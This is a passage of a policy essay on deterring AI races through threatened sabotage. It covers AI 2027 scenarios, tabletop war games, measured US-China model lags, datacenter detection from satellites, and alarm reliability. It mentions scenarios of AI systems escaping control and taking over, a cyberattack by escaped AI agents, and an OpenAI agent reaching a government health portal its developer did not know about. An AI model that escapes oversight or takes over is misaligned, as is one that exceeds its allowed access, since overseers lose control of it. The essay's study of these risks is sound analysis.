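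| Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* | Even months could be overwhelming | About a year from AGI to superintelligence | The key secrets, unless laboratories improve their security | Theft | A decisive advantage for whoever gets there first |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two to three months | Algorithmic progress at 50 times the ordinary pace in September 2027 | The leader's designs and plans, until August 2027 | Theft, then an offer of concessions for a pause | The United States refuses, and AI systems take over |
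| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None by December 2027, then a slowly growing American lead | Algorithmic progress at 200 times the ordinary pace for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent in February 2028 | That OpenBrain had trouble controlling its AI | Hacking, vague threats of war, negotiation | A treaty in July 2028 |

Speed explains less of the difference than one might expect. In the race ending, an AI that equals the best humans at every research task arrives in August 2027, and superintelligence follows four months later, in December. Four months is near the short end of what Hendrycks and Khoja consider long enough for sabotage. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which would give a rival anywhere from less than four weeks to twenty months.

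Secrecy doesn't explain why China refrains from sabotage either, since China follows OpenBrain closely until August. Hardened security matters more because it rules out easy, deniable attacks, but DeepCent hardens its site early and OpenBrain does not. In February 2027 OpenBrain's security still cannot keep out a determined state, and Chinese agents have the access they need to steal its best model. They could use that access to damage OpenBrain's work instead. The scenario assumes that China would rather catch up than hold its rival back, which is reasonable while China still hopes to win.

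The most consequential assumption in "AI 2027" is that governments hesitate. Under MAIM, states would be expected to escalate once hacking fails, but in the scenario they draw up plans for a strike and do not carry them out. China has good reasons for caution. OpenBrain's computing power is spread over campuses across the United States, so a physical attack would mean bombing many sites in a nuclear-armed country. An American strike on China's own zone would have a more concentrated target, but the zone is on the grounds of a very large nuclear power plant.

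Supporters of MAIM could fairly object that this makes the governments too passive. In the race ending, China's leader believes his government and perhaps his country are in mortal danger, yet he uses no force. The story would be just as coherent if he blockaded Taiwan in November 2027.

### What the scenario's authors have corrected

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added several notes to *AI 2027*. In July 2025 they reported that their revised forecast put the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. In December they replaced a graph of AI progress because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. They also noted that when the scenario came out, co-author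 Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer had been 2030.

These corrections concern dates, which matter less to MAIM than speed does. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", argues in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, that much the same events could unfold in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast AI improves once it takes off than on when it does. A later start would give governments more years to place spies and agree on red lines, but no more time to respond once a recursion began.

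So far the real pace looks close to the scenario's. The scenario's threefold gain in algorithmic progress for January 2027 would roughly double the overall pace, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. But the two measures differ, and one company's figures are weak evidence for judging the scenario's jump from a threefold to a 50-fold gain over the following eight months.

In July 2026 the same team published "Plan A". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes it as a wish list rather than another prediction. He also credits "AI 2027" with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though as a co-author he is not a neutral judge.

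### Games in which players sabotage each other

In tabletop exercises, people play governments and companies and react to each other's moves. A MIRI essay reports that in two such games, "Superintelligence Rising" and one based on "AI 2027", the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued at a reduced speed, and the situation was stable. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but said that the sample was limited.

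"Superintelligence Rising" is probably the game that its creators call Intelligence Rising. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), co-creator Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University describes a board game that usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Its facilitators ran 43 games in four years. The creators also built an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

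The "AI 2027" exercise gives more of the roles to individuals. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen players, including a US President, a chief of staff, one person who represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler, who played an AI that had escaped human control. The players had to assume that AI would develop as fast as it does in "AI 2027".

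That assumption limits what the game can add to the scenario. About 25 tabletop exercises informed "AI 2027", and later exercises then used its pace as their starting point. When sabotage only slows the race in both the games and the scenario, the two results are not fully independent evidence.

The results also depend on whoever decides how much damage a cyberattack does. If that person assumes that sabotage only causes delay, no player can use it to stop a project. The finding that sabotage never halted development may therefore reflect the organizers' assumptions more than the resilience of real datacenters. Even with perfect rules, the sample would be small. If sabotage failed to halt development in all of twenty independent games, the true chance of a halt could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

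The players' choices are better evidence. They resorted to sabotage readily, as MAIM's proposers predict states will. But the expectation of sabotage didn't lead either side to give up its project, as it would have to for MAIM to work as deterrence. The players may have been bolder than real leaders would be, because they had less to lose.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), gets a similar result from game theory, without human players. The model begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. A single round allows no time to retaliate or to learn from a limited attack, so it omits much of what the escalation ladder is meant to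 do.

Scenarios and games are most useful for finding gaps in a plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions of AI. Anyone who plays out MAIM has to decide which official learns of a recursion, from whom, and what that official can order the same week. But a coherent story may still be very unlikely. "AI 2027" depends on dozens of events happening in order, and Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures. Counting how such stories or games end is not a way to estimate how often a threat of sabotage would work.

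### How officials reason about a rival's project

In RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and must recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise closest to MAIM, which had been run six times. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support.

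The scenario gives the players much more help than a real government could count on, because they learn of the Chinese program a year before its target date without having to find it themselves. They still had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable and the American company's announcement were true. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Spies and satellites might reveal a program's budget and buildings, but would not answer these questions.

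Many of the proposals were meant to speed up American AI. Players often favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. How far they would go against China depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who worried most about falling behind recommended measures to speed up the United States or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

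Predd and colleagues found that players' estimates of the time left to act also depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. A state with several months to respond could therefore lose much of that time arguing about whether the response window had opened. Settling red lines in talks beforehand, as Hendrycks and Khoja advise, would help if officials could first agree among themselves on what AGI is.

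The exercise is weak evidence about whether threats would restrain China, because its organizers wrote China's opening move in advance. Richard Girven, who has worked on the series, values the exercises for showing how people reason, and sometimes falter, when technology moves faster than they can understand it. The series has continued in 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, but those exercises concerned a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

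RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes four runs of its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which players faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Sabotage may ruin a project even if the victim doesn't know who did it, but the victim's next move depends on whom it blames. A government whose datacenters failed during a crisis might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing, or blame its own AI and miss the saboteur's intended warning.

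## How large the measured gaps are

*AI 2027* puts its Chinese developer between two and six months behind the American one. Most estimates from 2026 put real Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. The 2026 estimates all compare released models, and they differ mainly in their tests and their definitions of catching up.

### How test scores become months

Nobody can see directly how many months one developer is behind another. Researchers instead score many models on a common scale, take the follower's best score on a given day, and find the last day on which the leader's best score was no higher. The lag is the time between those two days. If *F*(*s*) is the leader's best score by day *s* and *G*(*t*) is the follower's best score by day *t*, then

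lag on day *t* = *t* − (the latest *s* for which *F*(*s*) ≤ *G*(*t*)).

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculates lags this way using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests. Epoch often compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls.

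In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. No closed model had reached that score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The leading closed model on 20 April scored 157.7, about six points more. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That release widened the gap in points by more than a quarter but lengthened the lag in time by only three days.

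In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published in May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch repeated this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May. The average lag was four months and the average gap was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to eleven. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. They used a lenient test for catching up, counting an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

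Six months fits the eight-point gap better. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by nine to eleven points, depending on the edition of the index. At that pace, an eight-point gain takes six or seven months.

### American and Chinese models

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For this comparison, Epoch treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

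Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between countries resembles the gap between open and closed models. The two gaps are not identical, because Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model from May 2026, scored 153.2 on Epoch's index, slightly more than the best open-weight Chinese model released the following month.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and uses the results to estimate an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). In May 2026 CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to place DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April, about eight months behind the American frontier, with an ability similar to GPT-5's. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible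 because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public.

The eight-month gap amounted to a large difference in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, and CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

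CAISI's next estimate was smaller. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyberattack skills it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old.

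Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones only for cyberattacks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to get the best performance out of them.

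A lag of this size still leaves the follower with useful cyberweapons. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. It also listed a report that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A state behind in AI could use such a model to attack a datacenter whose operators were slow to update their software.

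### The model that seemed to close the gap

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes an analysis in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up.

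Other tests supported a more modest conclusion. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A government that measured the gap in the week of Kimi K3's release could have concluded that it had nothing to fear, then reached the opposite conclusion two months later.

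### Leads among the top developers

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, and a company can overtake its own leading model with a new one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but OpenAI's lead as a company lasted 194 days. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between companies since March 2023.

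Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In June 2026, Epoch scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, according to ProPakistani. In a later edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. The uncertainty range for each score is about eleven points wide, so the two models were effectively tied.

This closeness makes sabotage harder. A rival that stopped one American company would leave at least one other with models almost as good, so it would have to sabotage several companies at about the same time. If the US government merged the companies' projects, as it partly does in one ending of *AI 2027*, the rival would have fewer targets but would face a better-equipped leader.

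### Why released models can mislead

Many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, all five models scored between 95% and 100%, and GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview on one of them. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. An average that includes many easy tests will make the gap look smaller than it is.

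Differences in scores are also easy to mistake for differences in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and an Anthropic model 83.4. Converting this 3% difference into a lag requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. A few points can take a week or a year to gain, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

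Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way. Several leading Chinese companies deny it. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at cyberattacks than at other work. This would make sense if American companies' public models refuse most requests for help with attacks, because followers would then have fewer such outputs to train on. To the extent that distillation keeps lags short, a leader could lengthen them by keeping its best models for its own research instead of selling access to them.

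Companies don't release everything they build, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. If a leader keeps its best model to itself for three months while the follower releases immediately, a measured lag of six months means a real lag of nine. Chinese developers may hold models back too, in which case the measured lag could be longer than the real one.

A lag measured in months also leaves out differences in computing power. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same score on Epoch's index, but Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used only about a seventh as much computing power to train its model, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If the ratio is roughly right, DeepSeek is impressively efficient, perhaps partly because it could use eight more months of published research. But the leader can apply the same methods to far more chips, and so could probably run a faster recursion.

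### Whether the gap changed in 2026

The table lists the main estimates in order of the period they cover.

| Models compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Chinese and American, 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed, cyber only, models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
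| Open and closed, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months overall, 4 for cyber |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber only | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber only, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gaps show no clear trend. Epoch's average for open models rose by a month, while AISI's estimate for cyberattacks fell by about two or three months. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June, but each figure describes a single model.

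The gap probably widened in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, reported that a lag of three to six months could grow to about nine. At that point the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had recorded 60 for the best closed model and 51 for GLM-5.2. The difference had doubled from 9 points to 18, although Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in between. Tom's Hardware blamed the growing lag on tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and better defenses against distillation.

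A lag calculated in this way is slow to reflect any effect of automated research. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed from about October 2025. Suppose a follower was seven months behind when the leader doubled its speed that October, and the follower's own speed did not change. Until May 2026, the follower would still be reaching levels that the leader had passed at the old speed, so the lag would stay at seven months. It would then grow, reaching ten months by November.

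The estimates from late 2026 are compatible with this, but the chip rules and the defenses against distillation could explain them equally well. Chinese developers also use AI in their research, which would hide some of the effect. Scores at the frontier are a more direct clue. Globaia puts the best score on Epoch's index at 174, up from 161 in June. That 13-point rise took about half a year, while the previous rise of 11 points took more than eight months. Part of the difference may be an artifact, because Epoch periodically recalculates the whole index.

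Automating AI research has not yet put one American company far ahead of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI does a growing share of their research, and in June their best models were level on Epoch's index. This evidence is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a period when AI had sped up research only modestly, if at all, and people still directed it.

### What a steady lag cannot show about a recursion

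The lag in months, which is the usual headline figure, would also be slow to reveal a recursion. In the earlier example of a six-month lead and a tenfold recursion, the lag stays at six months while the capability gap grows to sixty months of progress at the old pace. A government that followed the lag would see no change when it most needed to act.

The difference in scores on the same day would be a better warning. At the pace of late 2025 and early 2026, six months of progress raised scores on Epoch's index by about eight points. One month into a tenfold recursion, the gap would be about 20 points. But a rival would see this only if the leader released or leaked its new models and the tests were still hard enough to measure them.

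The short lags were also recorded under conditions that a recursion could end. Followers have been able to learn from the leaders' products, from research papers and from former employees, and have had time to study each model before a much better one arrived.

The uncertainty in today's estimates would also matter much more in a recursion. If ten years of ordinary progress remained before superintelligence, a follower four months behind could start its own recursion before the leader finished, as long as the leader's recursion ran at no more than 30 times the ordinary pace. For a follower nine months behind, the limit is about 13 times. At ten times the ordinary pace, the largest capability gap would equal 40 months of ordinary progress for the first follower and 90 months for the second.

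## What a rival can observe

Benchmark scores describe models that a company has chosen to release. A recursion would run inside the company, perhaps with models that no customer ever uses, so a foreign government would have to infer it from other signs. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, argued that these signs are too poor for MAIM to rely on. He described four problems:

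1. Datacenters, chips and computing power are unreliable guides to how close a project is to superintelligence.
2. Progress may come in bursts that a rival cannot detect in time.
3. Many companies do the work, at many sites.
4. A rival that spies on a project closely enough to judge it can also copy it, which speeds up the race and raises tensions.

### Buildings and power

Large datacenters are the easiest sign to see. Epoch AI keeps a public database of them, using news reports, building permits and commercial satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers recognize an AI datacenter from above by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. When they read that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found likely buildings and matched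 them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also helps them estimate the number of chips. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. The researchers estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from the number and size of its fans, then calculate

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

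IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Omaha, it calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

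Rivals can see these sites early as well. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a state could not hide a new desert compound for superintelligence, and suggests that a rival would have at least a year to prepare.

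A rival would find it harder to be sure it had found every data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database that started with 13 of the largest American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that the database covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By 6 November 2026 the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. A superpower with its own satellites and spies can presumably find many more, but Chinese analysts can read American permits more easily than American analysts can read Chinese ones.

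Datacenters that escape notice can still be large. Epoch AI is most likely to miss those below 100 megawatts. For servers not made by Nvidia, it counts about 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt a chip uses, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 one-kilowatt chips. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

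Even a complete map would not show what the computers are being used for. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes that developers may use these sites to experiment, train models or serve customers. AI companies also rent much of their computing power under secret agreements, so outsiders may not know which company is using a building. Drones with thermal cameras can show when a site starts operating, but a busy chip gives off heat whether it is being used to serve customers or to design the next model. A satellite would not have detected the hundredfold rise, over six months, in the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for AI coding.

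A large shift toward internal research might have indirect effects, such as higher prices or tighter limits for customers, but a chip shortage would have the same effects.

### Chips

Chip sellers know best where their chips go. Outsiders can estimate each company's stock from sales figures, and Epoch AI assumes that buyers install chips about three months after purchase. Governments that license exports know more than other outsiders. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under license, because it is trying to build its own supply.

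If China succeeds, the United States will lose this source of information. The US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas datacenters on 16 November 2026. That may slow Chinese developers, but a datacenter operator in a third country knows who its customers are, and American officials can probably press it to identify them. They have much less leverage over a Chinese operator using Chinese chips. Export controls could therefore lengthen the American lead while making China's progress harder to follow.

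Analysts with an accurate count of a rival's chips can still misjudge its progress. In an example from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. They might also overlook a new model architecture that lets China do more with the chips it has. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, architectures and methods of learning from less data, along with talent and energy. Tracking these would probably improve the agencies' forecasts, but an algorithm is much easier to hide than a datacenter.

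### Training spread over many sites

Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers are learning to train models across several sites, which matters for detection as well as sabotage. Satellite images can show the buildings, but not which ones are used to train the same model. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than ten kilometers apart as one datacenter if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. When its researchers looked for a site in Meta's Prometheus project, they found Amazon and Microsoft datacenters in the same business park. An analyst could easily assign a building to the wrong project or count one project as several.

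A state could also avoid attention by using many smaller sites. Ten datacenters of 90 megawatts each would together approach the gigawatt scale of the largest projects, but each would be too small for Epoch AI to find reliably. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the 900 megawatts would cost about $34 billion. A public company would have trouble hiding that much spending from investors, but a government could spread it over several budgets.

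A recursion may be easier to spread across many sites than ordinary training, because thousands of AI researchers working on separate problems need to exchange less data than chips jointly training one model. Their larger experiments, and the training of each new generation, would probably still need big sites.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspections for decentralized development. Arnold objects that these inspections need tools that do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. He also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories were already developing frontier models, so an intelligence service has many organizations to watch even if each trains its models in one place. But companies are still building gigawatt-scale datacenters, which suggests that concentrating chips still has advantages.

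### Published models and the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

Anyone can test a new model on the day its developer releases it, which is how researchers measure the lags of four to nine months discussed above. Rivals can examine Chinese developers' work especially closely because most of their leading models are open-weight. A release shows what a developer could do some time earlier, but not what it has built since or how its methods might improve.

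DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is Arnold's main example of a surprise. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for frontier models, and credited better algorithms for part of its success. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It inferred that American intelligence agencies had not looked closely enough to warn them.

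The surprise over DeepSeek is good evidence for Arnold's claim that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, since analysts who judged the company by its hardware would have underestimated it. But DeepSeek was catching up cheaply, not taking the lead, so the case does not show that a follower could overtake the leader without anyone noticing. Policymakers may also have been surprised because nobody briefed them, rather than because the information was unavailable. More attention would fix the lack of briefing, but it would only partly fix the difficulty of judging progress from hardware.

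DeepSeek also chose to publish R1. A company using a similar improvement to start a recursion could keep it secret, and foreign governments might learn of it only through spies.

### Staff and research methods

A rival can learn some of what an AI developer is doing from its researchers' papers and conference talks, its job advertisements, and researchers' moves between employers. These signs are easy to collect, but most appear after the work has been done. Spies can learn more, and sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest monitoring the professional activities of a rival's AI scientists as well as their employers' projects.

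The two superpowers do not have equal access to each other's AI work. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax and an authoritarian government faces fewer restrictions in hunting for foreign spies at home. China's open models partly make up for this by giving American analysts something to study. China may therefore know more about American methods, while the United States knows more about the results of Chinese ones. This is an unstable basis for mutual deterrence, since each government may overestimate how much the other can see.

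Spying, unlike satellite imagery, could also help the rival start its own recursion. To recognize a recursion, a spy might need to read the results of AI systems' experiments and the code that assigns research to those systems, which would also be useful for starting one. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to monitor, steal or sabotage its work. Its natural response is to improve security, which leaves the rival with less information and more reason to assume the worst.

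Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower and avoid sabotage. Private companies often have the opposite incentive, because investors reward them for being close to a breakthrough. Analysts would have to allow for both kinds of distortion, possibly in statements about the same project.

### What companies revealed in 2026

The most relevant sign for MAIM is how much of a company's AI research its own AI carries out. The company's managers can measure this continuously, but outsiders usually depend on what it publishes. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". By this measure, the share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

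This is much better information than a satellite could provide. The public learned of the August figure within weeks, but took about thirteen months to learn of the acceleration that METR found. A foreign government could use regular updates to follow the gradual automation that MIRI considers hard to police with a red line.

But two figures are too few to predict when Claude might lead nearly all of the research. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% around February 2028. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the share follows that pattern, and the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep growing as fast as they did between February and August, it will pass 90% as early as February 2027. Even a share of 100% would not necessarily be a recursion, because people might still choose the goals and check the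 results. Anthropic could also stop publishing the figure just when rivals most wanted to see it.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so rivals know roughly when one leading company hopes to approach MAIM's red line. They can learn little from a target date, however, about whether the company is on schedule.

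On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A rival's mathematicians could learn a good deal from the papers about what the model had achieved. But they could not test the model, or tell how much computing power the work took, how often the model failed or whether it was equally good at AI research. The public likewise learned of Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company let METR examine them.

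Developers may also know less about their own systems than a rival would assume. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, which VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes as a health data portal. OpenAI learned of the access only in August. A company could therefore honestly assure a rival that its agents were following the rules and still be wrong. The incident is evidence about how well a developer monitors its AI, but it does not show that OpenAI was further ahead or behind than people thought.

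### When an alarm is probably false

Combining these signs helps only if they rarely point to a recursion that isn't happening. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has started one. Its analysts raise an alarm in 80% of cases where there is a recursion, and in 10% of cases where there is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a recursion after an alarm is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30.

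In 1,000 such cases, the analysts would catch 40 of the 50 recursions but also raise 95 false alarms, so only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, because it would reduce the chance of a recursion from 5% to about 1%.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Analysts detect every recursion | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 5% | 46% |
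| A second, independent source also raises an alarm | 77% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% |

Detecting a larger share of recursions barely makes an alarm more reliable when recursions are rare. Checking for innocent explanations helps more, for instance by finding out whether a suspicious datacenter serves customers. A second source helps only if it is independent. Two agencies that rely on the same report of a chip shipment have only one piece of evidence between them. Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly check had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the government would have a 72% chance of at least one in a year.

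A frightened government may still attack if an alarm has a 30% chance of being right, as the earlier calculation of when to strike showed. Seven in ten such attacks would be mistakes.

### The reply to Arnold

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to Rehman and colleagues, that the danger comes from the race rather than from MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on rival AI projects and prepare cyberattacks on datacenters with or without MAIM, because this is what their intelligence services and cyber commands are for. They add that states will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one.

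The fact that rejecting MAIM would not improve visibility does not answer Arnold's doubt about whether the threat would deter anyone. A government that thinks it can hide a recursion has little reason to hold back. Even if the recursion took many months, rivals would have time to sabotage it only if they saw some sign of it early enough.

### Letting outsiders in

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the transparency they want to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another to show they were not hiding missile deployments. An overflight can reveal a missile site but not what software a datacenter is running, so inspectors would have to go inside.

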